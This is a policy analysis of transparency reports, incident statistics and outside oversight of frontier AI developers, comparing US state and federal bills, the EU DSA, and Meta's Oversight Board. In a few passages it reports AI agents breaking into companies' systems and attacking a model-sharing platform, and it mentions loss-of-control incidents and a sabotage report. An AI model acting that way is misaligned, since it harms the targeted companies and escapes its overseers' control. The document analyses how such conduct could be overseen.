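An overseer that doesn't depend on the developer's money can still do poor work without anyone noticing. Outsiders therefore need reports on the overseer as well as on the developer. People use the term "transparency report" for three different documents:

- **The model report.** A developer publishes it with each new model.
- **The audit summary.** A developer publishes it after an outside audit, usually with a redacted copy of the auditor's full report.
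- **The overseer's annual report.** An oversight body describes its own year, including what it asked for and didn't get.

### What the laws require

California's rules for model reports, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), require every frontier developer to publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else it did to follow its safety framework. Developers must publish the report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model, so a developer may publish several in a year or none.

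The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a section of the RAISE Act, copies this list almost word for word. The Illinois General Assembly copied it too, but requires large developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format to make the claims easier to check. In all three states, a developer can meet the duty with the document it already publishes alongside a model. None of the three laws requires developers to report test conditions, so a company could summarise an assessment in a sentence or two.

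The U.S. House's FRONTIER Act would extend the risk items to every frontier developer, though a small developer with no framework might have little to report. It would also let a developer that supplies a model confidentially for security reasons delay publishing the model report, as long as the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security gets the report on time.

None of the four texts requires a model report for a model that stays inside the company, because a developer has to produce one only when it makes the model available to others. Large developers have to send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but these summaries are confidential.

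Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act specifies what the "high-level summary" of an audit must contain. A company could therefore emphasise the favourable findings, and readers would have to check the summary against the redacted report.

No law requires a full annual report from an oversight body. The nearest thing is a yearly summary of incidents by a government agency.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
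|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on each model | Basic facts, plus risk summaries from large developers | Same as California | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Basic facts and risk information from all frontier developers, machine-readable |
| Published audit summary | None | None | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | The same, for compliance audits and IVO assessments |
| Government's annual report | Anonymised totals on incidents, and a separate report on whistleblowers | Anonymised totals on incidents, other safety information, suggested changes to the law | Same as New York | Anonymised totals on incidents |
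| First annual report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 | By 1 January 2028 |

### Who may redact

The developer redacts its own model reports and the published copies of audits. The three states allow redactions for the same reasons: to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

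The FRONTIER Act adds a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the list of material that may be redacted. This could remove a great deal, since readers who want to know whether a model is safe mostly look for information about those mechanisms. The Under Secretary would still get the unredacted text.

Government agencies also have to leave sensitive material out of their incident summaries, but no provision requires them to disclose that they have done so, whereas developers must describe their redactions. An agency could still mark each omission where it occurs, as Anthropic did in the sabotage report that METR reviewed.

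### The incident summaries due in 2027 and 2028

California's Office of Emergency Services has to produce annual incident summaries "beginning January 1, 2027", and the attorney general has to summarise whistleblower reports from the same date. The wording doesn't clearly set that date as a deadline, so the first summaries might appear later in 2027. California's second summaries follow in 2028, the same year as the first summary required by the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), another section of the RAISE Act. Illinois has no report due until 2029.

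A federal summary would also be due by January 2028 if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its present form. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. If the sponsors have to reintroduce the bill next year, they will probably change the summary's due date.

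These summaries will be most people's only official account of AI incidents, because all three state laws exempt the underlying reports from public-records requests. Their wording creates several problems.

California's definition of a critical safety incident excludes a loss of control that injures nobody, while the FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control. Even if both agencies reported correctly, California's first summary could therefore list very few or no incidents for a year in which AI agents broke into several companies' systems, while a federal summary of the same year might list all of those break-ins.

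Each summary also covers the incidents that officials have *reviewed* since the last summary. An office that falls behind may count an incident from 2027 in its total for 2028, and a year in which it clears its backlog will seem to have had more incidents than it did.

Anonymity is hard to preserve when there are so few developers. Anyone who follows the news would recognise an incident in which hundreds of agents attacked a platform for sharing models. An agency trying to protect anonymity might describe such a case so vaguely that nobody could learn from it.

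Finally, none of the four texts requires figures on how much people use the models, so readers can't turn incident counts into rates.

### Comparing one year with the next

Suppose Larkfield records 10 incidents in one year and 30 in the next, while use of its models grows from 100 million to 1 billion agent sessions. The number of incidents has tripled, but the rate has fallen by 70%, from 0.10 to 0.03 incidents per million sessions.

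An annual report should print both the number of incidents and the rate per session. A critic could quote the number and Larkfield the rate, and both would be right. The number matters to the people who deal with the damage, because 30 victims need more help than 10. The rate is better evidence of whether a typical session has become safer.

Either reading could still be wrong, because recorded incidents depend on three things:

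recorded incidents = use × true rate × share detected

The recorded count depends first on detection. If Larkfield's monitoring caught 10% of incidents in the first year and an improved system caught 60% in the second, the true numbers were 100 and 50. Incidents halved while the recorded count tripled from 10 to 30, and the true rate fell by 95%. If instead the monitoring team couldn't keep up with the growth in use, and the share of incidents it caught fell from 50% to 10%, the true numbers were 20 and 300, and the rate rose by half, from 0.2 to 0.3 per unit.

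Changing the definition of an incident can have the same effect. Suppose that in the second year Larkfield began to count only incidents that injured someone, and that 120 incidents would have counted under the old definition. Under the old definition, the rate rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Suppose instead that Larkfield widened the definition, and that only 8 of the 30 incidents would have counted before. Then incidents fell from 10 to 8 under the old definition.

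Such changes are likely. California's Department of Technology must advise by January 2027, and every year after, on whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the coverage thresholds. A higher threshold would remove some companies' incidents from the total without improving safety.

The simplest remedy for a changed definition is to count at least one year under both the old and new versions. Detection is harder to correct for, but an agency can estimate the share of incidents a developer detects by checking its logs for incidents that came to light another way. If victims report ten incidents and the developer had already logged four of them, the developer is probably catching around 40% of incidents. This assumes that the developer can spot the incidents victims notice about as easily as the rest. California's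 emergency office could try this because the state's reporting system accepts reports from the public, although the law lets the office ignore those reports.

Chance also matters when the numbers are small. Suppose incidents happen independently and use grows tenfold. If incidents rise from 10 to 30, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in the incident rate is about 39% to 85%. If they rise from 1 to 3, the interval runs from a 97% fall in the rate to nearly a tripling, which is too wide to show whether the rate rose or fell. The first state summaries may well contain numbers that small.

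Comparisons between companies have the same difficulties, and companies also sell different things. A developer whose customers mostly ask for recipes should have a lower rate than one whose agents run servers. Rates by type of use would be much fairer than one figure per company.

### Tracking recommendations and refusals

An annual report can show whether anyone acted on the previous year's recommendations. The overseer needs a numbered list of recommendations that it carries over from year to year, and it should separate what the developer says it has done from what the overseer has checked. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, publishes figures on how many of its recommendations Meta has adopted.

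The AI laws do a poor job of tracking whether companies follow recommendations. An Illinois auditor must recommend improvements where it finds material deviations, but the company doesn't have to reply, and the next year's auditor doesn't have to review the earlier recommendations. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would send the Under Secretary its opinion on how a very large developer plans to respond. The bill requires publication of only the original assessment, so the public would see what the IVO recommended but not whether the developer did it.

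Oversight bodies can easily publish companies' refusals. A statement such as "We asked for 40 sets of records, received 31, and waited 74 days for one of them" reveals no trade secret and helps readers judge how much confidence to place in the findings. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to disclose such limits, but an Illinois auditor can list everything it saw without mentioning what the company withheld.

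A low number of refusals can be misleading, though. An auditor who has learned that Larkfield never hands over staff messages may stop asking for them, and Larkfield's record will then show no refusals. The report should also name the evidence the auditor considered necessary but didn't request.

### Evidence for lawmakers

Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Singer and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to soften the dilemma by producing evidence about risks that can inform later laws. Bommasani and colleagues had earlier made a similar case for policies that generate evidence, and added that an incident reporting system can reveal where existing regulators lack the authority to act.

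Annual summaries are well suited to informing changes in the law if they contain the right details. For example, the state reporting forms include a question about whether each incident involved internal use of a model. If most incidents did, legislators would have a strong reason to extend model reports to systems used only inside the company. In New York and Illinois, the agencies' summaries must include any changes to the law that they recommend.

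At the conference Saxena covered, Representative Sam Liccardo said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside auditing. This support may be broad partly because the present duties place little burden on the companies.

### Making false statements punishable

Officials can punish a company for false claims it has put in writing. California forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban could cover an interview or a blog post, since it isn't limited to required documents. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. New York and Illinois have the same rules.

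The penalties are modest. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as does the Illinois General Assembly. All three penalty clauses cover only large developers, so a smaller developer that lies about its model breaks the law but faces no fine under them.

The FRONTIER Act is stricter in some respects. Its penalty applies to every frontier developer and can reach $1 million a day, so a false claim left uncorrected for 30 days could cost $30 million. But the ban on false statements that applies to developers in general covers only inaccuracies in model reports that the developer knows about. If the federal law replaced the state ones, a company that exaggerated its safeguards in a press interview might face less legal risk, though the FTC could still treat the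 exaggeration as deceptive.

A ban on false statements in transparency reports works only on specific claims. A prosecutor can check "our filter blocked 98% of 5,000 test prompts in March" against the test records, but can do little with "our safeguards are robust". Penalties for false statements therefore give companies a reason to stay vague, so a law meant to produce accurate reports has to specify how detailed they must be.

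### What an overseer should report each year

The table proposes a minimum for any body that oversees a frontier developer, whether it's a regulator, an auditor or a nonprofit.

| Item | What to publish | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Number and type of requests for records, model access and interviews, and how many the developer met in full, in part or not at all | To judge how much the findings rest on |
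| Refusals | The reason for each, and what the overseer couldn't assess as a result | To tell a clean result from a blocked one |
| Delays | Typical and longest waits, and any that ran past a model's release | Late evidence can't affect a release |
| Redactions | Number, location, who asked for each, the reason, and any the overseer disputes | To see whether secrecy affects the conclusions |
| Findings | Each finding with its date, the model version and the level of assurance | To know what still applies |
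| Responses | What the developer said it would do, and what the overseer has verified | To separate promises from changes |
| Open items | Unresolved recommendations from every earlier year, with their age | To stop old problems from disappearing |
| Budget | Income by source, spending, staff numbers, and any free access or computing | To assess independence and capacity |

When an overseer publishes incident figures, it should also state the definition of an incident in force, how much the systems were used, and how people discovered the incidents. If the definition has changed, the overseer should recount earlier years using the new one.

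Most of this is bookkeeping that a competent overseer does anyway. The serious objection is that evaluators who work by invitation may lose access if they publish a list of refusals. A contract can address this in advance by giving the evaluator the right to publish the numbers without the developer's approval. If a developer won't agree even to that, it is useful for the evaluator to know before the work begins.

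Regulators have less excuse for gaps in their reporting. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the office that runs the RAISE Act consider further reporting and publication requirements, including for information from after a critical incident. New York could probably ask developers for usage figures without a new statute. The office can also include anything it considers relevant to frontier model safety in its annual report, which seems to cover its own staffing and backlog.

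### When companies decide whether they are covered

New York City already requires employers to publish audit results for a different kind of AI, automated hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers who use these tools to make or substantially assist hiring decisions must have them audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

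For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The researchers couldn't conclude that the other 95% of employers had broken the law. Each employer decides whether its tool plays a large enough part in hiring to be covered, and it doesn't have to publish that decision. Some employers surely didn't use such tools. Because outsiders can't tell an employer that has no duty from one that ignores it, the study uses the term "null compliance" rather than non-compliance.

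The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city's consumer department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, so an annual report based on its figures would have shown nearly perfect compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, it routed only a quarter of them correctly.

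AI laws can avoid the first of these problems with a public list of covered companies. Illinois will publish one from its register of large frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally. Latham & Watkins notes that California has no registration requirement, so a reader who finds no report from a company can't easily tell whether it is breaking the law or is too small to be covered. Solving the second problem requires an agency that actively looks for violations. This is far less work than checking every employer in New York, because there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers to watch.

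### Voluntary disclosure can go backwards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023, scores AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do, and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., December 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people used their main models after release, and the effects of that use.

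The fall partly reflects changed definitions, as in the Larkfield example. In 2025 the researchers scored several companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. They also introduced new indicators, so a company could lose points while disclosing exactly what it had before. But this can't be the whole explanation, because companies' scores moved in opposite directions on the same new test. IBM's rose from 64 to 95, while Meta's fell from 60 to 31.

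The scores came out before California's law took effect, so they describe a mostly voluntary system. They are good evidence that voluntary disclosure can shrink and that competitors disclose very different amounts. They don't measure safety, because a company earns the point for publishing information whether it is reassuring or alarming, and the index can't establish that the information is true.

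The new laws will fill only some of the gaps. Model reports under SB 53 cover risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators, but not computing power or the effects of use after release, where the index found companies especially opaque.

### Reports and audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act combines nearly all the measures that AI laws use separately. The largest online platforms must publish reports on content moderation every six months and send a record of almost every moderation decision to a public database. Each year they pay for an independent audit. If the auditor makes recommendations, the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out or why it won't, and must publish that report too. An auditor who couldn't examine something has to explain why. Platforms may cut confidential passages from the published versions, but they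 must send regulators the complete versions and their reasons for the cuts.

This is much closer to the minimum in the table than anything in American AI law. The results have still been mixed.

In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. A remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, and X's data had the most inconsistencies. The platforms only partly followed the database's structure, which didn't fully suit what they had to report. A comparison of removal counts across platforms would therefore have reflected differences in how platforms kept records as well as in how they moderated content.

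The study also counts in the system's favour. Researchers found the inconsistencies because the law required two accounts of the same activity, which could be checked against each other. AI regulators could do the same with little effort by comparing a developer's incident reports with its model reports and quarterly summaries.

The Commission responded with standard templates. Platforms started collecting data for them in July 2025 and published the first standardized reports in early 2026, more than two years after the first reports under the Act. California, New York and Illinois would save themselves trouble by agreeing on one form before their agencies have several years of incompatible figures.

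The first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act came out in November 2024. The Act's vaguer duties, such as the duty to reduce "systemic risks", had no settled standard. Under the rules, auditors are to draw on the benchmarks that each platform uses to monitor its own compliance. Two audits of the same duty can therefore apply different tests, so it is unwise to rank platforms by their results. Audits that check frontier developers against their own safety frameworks will be hard to compare for the same reason.

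In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included an inadequate public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. Disclosure duties backed by penalties can therefore be enforced, but this fine came two years after formal proceedings began.

### Is a year too long?

Critics say that AI changes too quickly for annual reports. If a report covers a calendar year and appears three months after the year ends, the average incident in it is nine months old at publication and the oldest is fifteen. A developer that makes a major release about every 110 days will have released two or three models since the average incident, so such a report is not a reliable source of warnings.

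The criticism is much weaker for information that stays useful despite a delay. It is an objection to using one document for both time-sensitive and longer-term information. A developer that refused a third of its auditor's requests last year will probably still be difficult this year. A recommendation that has been open for three years is more informative than a new one, and measuring trends requires a fixed period and a stable definition.

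The usual way to fill the gap between annual reports is to require updates when certain events occur. The laws already contain several such requirements. A model report is due with each release, and a material change to a safety framework requires a published justification within 30 days. Incident reports are due within hours or days. If an IVO withdrew a favourable finding under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have seven days to answer the supplementary report, and the IVO would have another seven to give its opinion. The Under Secretary would have both within 28 days of the IVO's original conclusion, which is soon enough to matter before the next major release. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model.

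These updates have their own weakness, because someone has to decide that the triggering event has happened. In the three states, each large developer's framework describes how the developer itself determines that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer that sets a high threshold can make many small changes without ever triggering one. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set the criteria, which is clearly better. The IVO's seven-day deadline for a supplementary report starts only when the IVO reaches its own conclusion, so the deadline never starts if the IVO isn't looking.

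Many of the fastest updates are also secret. Incident reports go to the government, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to publish an IVO's supplementary report. Larkfield could publish a favourable assessment in January and its IVO could withdraw that finding in March, but the January version would stay on Larkfield's website as the latest public assessment until the next assessment report, perhaps in July. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence to the bill that requires the developer to post a short notice beside the old assessment within a few days, even if the details had to stay confidential.

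## Outside panels set up by companies

Meta's Oversight Board has been ruling on Meta's decisions since January 2021, which makes it the longest test of an outside panel created by the company it oversees. The Board reviews content moderation, or which posts stay up on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its position is similar to that of an AI overseer because Meta has promised to obey some of its rulings but controls the software, data and staff that carry them out.

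### How the Board works

In April 2018, during scandals over privacy and election interference, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested a body "almost like a Supreme Court" for the company. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) describes the design of the resulting board and is the most thorough scholarly critique of it.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, committing $130 million at the start and another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, but it can decline to add more. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026 that Meta had cut the Board's money for the year and told members it might stop paying after 2028. A month later, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, by Board co-chair Carozza,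 announced a top-up that covers the Board's work through 2028.

The charter provided for 40 members, each serving up to three three-year terms. The Board has never come close to 40 and had about 20 members in 2026. Meta picked many of the first members, but the Board now recruits its own, according to *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member's essay in Just Security.

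Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can take a case to the Oversight Board, and Meta can refer cases itself. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* counts 558,235 cases submitted that year, eight of them from Meta, and 65 decisions. That is about one decision for every 8,600 submissions, so the Board looks for posts that raise wider questions. Almost half of the decisions were short summaries, which the Board issues when Meta admits its mistake as soon as the Board asks about a post. For years the Board couldn't review decisions about accounts, advertising, groups or the promotion of posts by algorithms. It took up its first review of disabled accounts in the second half of 2025, according to Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

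A ruling binds Meta on the post in question, and Meta must also apply it to identical posts in a similar context where feasible. The Board can add recommendations about Meta's rules and systems, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but may reject. The Board's staff then track what Meta does and ask for proof.

In 2023 the Board used both powers in a case about Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia. It ordered Meta to take down a video in which he threatened his opponents with violence, and it recommended suspending his accounts. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor who sits on the Board, recalled in Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino's *Scaling Laws* (2026) that members feared Hun Sen would expel Facebook from the country. Meta took down the video anyway, but it didn't suspend the accounts.

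### What the 75% figure counts

By mid-2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), reports that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, by the Board's count. The annual report puts the figure at 74% and breaks down Meta's responses as of August 2025.

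| What Meta did | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented, as published information shows | 60 | 19% |
| Partly implemented, as published information shows | 47 | 15% |
| Reported progress | 89 | 28% |
| Said it had done the work or already did it, without publishing proof | 47 | 15% |
| Declined | 46 | 15% |
| Omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

Published evidence therefore showed that Meta had fully or partly implemented 107 of these 315 recommendations, or 34%. The Board's figure of about three-quarters also counts unfinished work and work supported only by Meta's own statements. (The first four rows add up to 77%, slightly more than the headline figure, and the annual report doesn't explain the difference.) The Board's five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, goes further and says that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the recommendations,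 which its own table doesn't support.

The table is good reporting. The Board separates what it has verified from what Meta claims, which most overseers don't do, and the number of demonstrated changes rose by 32 in a year. The single percentage that members and journalists repeat is the problem. An AI panel that reported its results with a similar percentage could claim a developer had adopted a safeguard that was still only planned.

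Like the NTSB's count, the percentage gives every recommendation the same weight. Adding a definition to a rulebook counts as much as labelling AI-generated images, which Meta began to do in 2024 after the Board recommended it. Since the Board decides what to recommend, it could also raise its score by recommending easier changes.

Douek mainly objects that the Board tracks what Meta does, not whether anyone is better off. The Board has since published some figures on effects. In 2024 it persuaded Meta to relax its rule on "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr" that had led to more removals than any other word. The Board's data team then found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number using the word had risen by 19.5%. But the team compared two periods without a control group. Israel killed the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar in October 2024, at the start of the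 second period, which could have raised the use of the word even if the rule had not changed. People also disagree about whether an increase in such posts is a good result.

It is uncertain how widely Meta applies even the Oversight Board's binding rulings. When Douek wrote, neither Meta nor the Board had publicly tracked how often Meta applied a ruling to identical posts.

### The cross-check dispute

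The Board gets most of its inside information by asking Meta questions, and it cannot force Meta to answer. In its 2021 review of the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol, the Board asked the company 46 questions. The company refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Some of the unanswered questions were about whether Facebook's design had amplified Trump's posts, which was arguably the most important issue in the case.

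The Board also asked in that case about cross-check, a programme that gives posts by prominent users an extra review before Meta removes them. Meta later told the Board that cross-check affected only a small number of decisions. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from leaked internal documents, that the programme covered millions of users. The Board had no way to discover for itself that Meta's answer was misleading. The following month it complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming.

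Meta then asked the Board to review the programme. In its opinion, published in December 2022, the Board found that posts by listed users stayed up for days after Meta had identified them as breaking the rules. In Aswad, Carozza and colleagues' *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, the Board's co-chairs point out that such posts spread most widely during this period. Meta agreed to adopt most of the Board's 32 recommendations at least in part, and the Board later reported that Meta had cut its list of exemptions from enforcement by more than half. The Board obtained real changes to a system that Meta had hidden from it, but only after an employee had leaked the documents.

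In October 2026, Meta's automated systems disabled accounts belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement, on a weekend of planned demonstrations. The Board said the accounts should have been in the cross-check programme, which would probably have prevented the error, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026). It also said it remained unclear why Meta hadn't fixed the problem much faster. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board had asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election work performs. Four years later, Meta still hadn't produced any, the Board complained in Exame's *Comitê da Meta diz estar preocupado com 'falhas recorrentes' no controle* (2026).

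The Board admits in its five-year review that it never gets as much access as it would like. Its experience supports writing a right to information into an AI panel's charter and giving the panel a source inside the company other than management. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest in *How to design an AI ethics board* that such a panel could be a contact point for whistleblowers. Employees would have to trust the panel before they used it this way.

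### Meta changes its rules

In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech. Meta also stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations. It didn't consult the Board on any of these changes. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* describes the Board as blindsided and calls its first statement, which welcomed the revision of fact-checking, "bizarrely upbeat". In April, when the new rules were already in place, the Board criticised the changes as hasty and made 17 recommendations about them.

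Meta kept its promise to the Oversight Board while it rewrote the rules for billions of users. It had agreed to obey rulings on individual posts, and it continued to do so. A company can therefore comply with every ruling its panel makes even while making its largest policy change in recent years.

AI developers can do the same. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it largely dropped that commitment from its safety framework in February 2026, according to the essay in Just Security. A panel that could only enforce the framework would have had to enforce the weaker version from then on. Advance notice of any weakening would help, if it gave the panel time to publish an opinion before the change took effect. The company could still go ahead, but only after the panel had had the chance to object publicly.

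Meta did ask the Board for advice later, when it wanted to expand Community Notes abroad. Users write the corrections in this system, which replaced Meta's fact-checking in the United States. In March 2026 the Board advised Meta to keep the system out of some countries, including those with repressive governments or armed conflicts. Jahangir's *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (2026) reports that Meta told the Board it had only limited data from the American trial. The advice came early enough to be useful this time, but it was based on little evidence, and Meta had chosen when to ask for it.

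### Critics and defenders of the Board

Douek credits the Board with real independence from Meta and with reforms that campaigners had sought for years without success. But she compares it to courts in authoritarian states, which are left fairly independent as long as they avoid matters that threaten the regime. She also accuses the Board of avoiding the hardest questions. In the Trump case, for instance, it upheld the suspension but sent the question of its length back to the company.

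Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board's creation from inside the company, gave it a C in an interview with Platformer. She said its short funding cycles made members reluctant to push back, and that for many of them the job is "a very nice paycheck". Jan Penfrat, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* that moderation at Meta has got worse since the Board began. Even if he is right, that doesn't show the Board failed, since moderation might have got even worse without it.

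Members defend the Board in roughly this way. Yoshino says it should be compared with having no Board at all, and that its "keyhole" view of Meta is more than any other outsider has. He has seen no evidence that the Board shielded Meta from regulation. The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act while the Board was operating, which supports him, but nobody can know what American legislators would have done without the Board.

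Yoshino also thinks the recommendations have mattered more than the binding rulings, many of which corrected obvious mistakes. Before he joined, he cared mostly about whether the Board's decisions would be binding. Klonick, who isn't a member, agrees that the recommendations have been surprisingly valuable. She adds that the Board gave campaign groups an open way to reach Meta, when previously they had needed to know someone there. This is a stronger argument for the Board than its perfect record on single posts, but it means the Board works mainly by persuasion.

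Members of Meta's Oversight Board have a financial interest in its working with AI companies, because they are paid for their work and may soon need another sponsor. Some AI companies have privately told the Board that they would be open to working with it, according to Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. Meta would first have to approve changes to the Board's legal documents, so it can prevent the Board from advising its AI competitors. As of April 2026, Meta hadn't said whether it would approve the changes.

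### What an AI panel could check

In August 2026 the Oversight Board found that Meta had been wrong to remove two videos of sexual harassment on buses in India and Brazil. NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta* reports that Meta restored them with warning screens and age limits. Any adult with an account can check that the videos are back.

Suppose a panel ordered Larkfield to remove certain virology papers from its training data, and Larkfield announced that it had done so. Nobody outside the company could confirm this by using the model, so the panel would need the training records and someone able to read them.

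Compliance with a ruling on even a single answer is harder to check than compliance with a ruling on a post, which is either up or taken down. If the panel ordered Larkfield's chatbot to stop giving a particular dangerous answer, Larkfield might block only one wording of the question. The chatbot might also refuse the question today and answer it after the next update.

A panel of 20 part-time members can't do this checking alone. Schuett and colleagues doubt that a part-time board would have the time or expertise to review a company's risk management properly, and suggest that it could commission outside audits. An AI panel would therefore need auditors with the kind of access METR has at Anthropic, and would rely on their findings when making its rulings.

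Meta's compliance with the Board's rulings is also weaker evidence than it seems of how an AI developer would behave. Restoring a video costs Meta almost nothing, while a ruling that delayed a new model could cost its developer a lot. The Hun Sen case is the best evidence that Meta will comply at some expense, but Cambodia is a small market. The Board would be too slow for AI releases, since a decision can take most of a year.

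Some decisions at an AI company resemble a ruling on a social media post, and a panel could sensibly start with those. For example, when an embedded evaluator disputes a redaction, the panel could read the passage in confidence and decide whether the company must publish it. Readers could then see whether the passage appeared. At present, METR can object publicly to Anthropic's redactions, but no outsider can settle the dispute.

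A panel can also study a product without the company's help. According to The Verge, the Board has tested AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic for censorship, and its main finding was that the systems applied repressive laws globally. The Board could raise that concern with ordinary user access, but it would need more access to find out why the models behaved that way.

### The proposals of 2026

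In a proposal published in July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos call on frontier developers to set up independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. Each body would have irrevocable funding. Its members would come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and be removable only for cause. Its charter would separate binding decisions from advice, and the company would have to respond publicly to both. The body would apply standards that the company can't change when they become inconvenient, such as international human rights law.

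The founding member who wrote in Just Security would go further, replacing the single sponsor with an industry-wide fund and having the panel warn of risks before harm occurs instead of waiting for complaints. Engineers and public health specialists would sit on the panel alongside lawyers. Including engineers would address a weakness of the Meta model when applied to AI, since Douek notes that the Board had none.

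Several companies seem unlikely to share a panel. Yoshino says that he and his colleagues approached other technology firms without success. Companies worried about confidentiality and saw the Oversight Board as too closely tied to Meta. They could also read its published opinions for free, so they had little reason to pay for their own. If the Board were being set up today, he would want many companies to fund it from the start, but he wouldn't want one body to oversee them all.

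He also predicted in August 2026 that AI companies wouldn't create such panels until a crisis forced them to, as one had forced Meta. The break-ins that summer were a crisis of a kind, and the companies responded by inviting evaluators in. Evaluators can find out what happened inside a company, which a panel of lawyers can't, but they can't make binding decisions, so the two ideas complement each other better than their supporters usually suggest.

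Human rights law is a less convincing standard for some of the most serious risks. It is very useful on censorship, privacy and discrimination, where courts have weighed competing rights for decades. But it sets no limit on how much a model may help someone make a pathogen before the developer has to hold it back. A panel would be no better placed to settle that question than anyone else who carries out an adequacy assessment.

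Suzanne Nossel, another member of the Board, has written about Claude's constitution, an 80-page document that sets out the values Anthropic wants its model to have. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, written shortly after Anthropic published the constitution in early 2026, she objects that it instructs the model but gives users no rights. She wants users to have clear rules, explanations of decisions that affect them, and a way to contest harmful answers or unexplained refusals. She also wants an independent body to review whether Anthropic follows the constitution. Yoshino and Lemos share her complaint that nobody outside the company can enforce it.

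The Meta model carries over most easily here. Users would bring the cases, as they do at Meta, and the panel could see the answers they complained about. It could then look for the wider fault behind a bad refusal, as the Board does with a wrongly removed post. But user complaints wouldn't have revealed any of the summer's break-ins, because those began in tests inside the companies. A complaints panel would be a useful addition to audits and investigations but shouldn't replace them.

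### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's committee

AI developers have so far preferred to put their special safeguards inside corporate governance, where a body can influence the whole company, not just individual decisions.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors. Yoshino and Lemos report that these appointees now form a majority of the board. This potentially gives the Trust much more power than the Oversight Board has, because directors can replace a chief executive. But that power is indirect, since the trustees don't rule on whether a model is safe, and their appointees have to balance Anthropic's mission against shareholders' interests.

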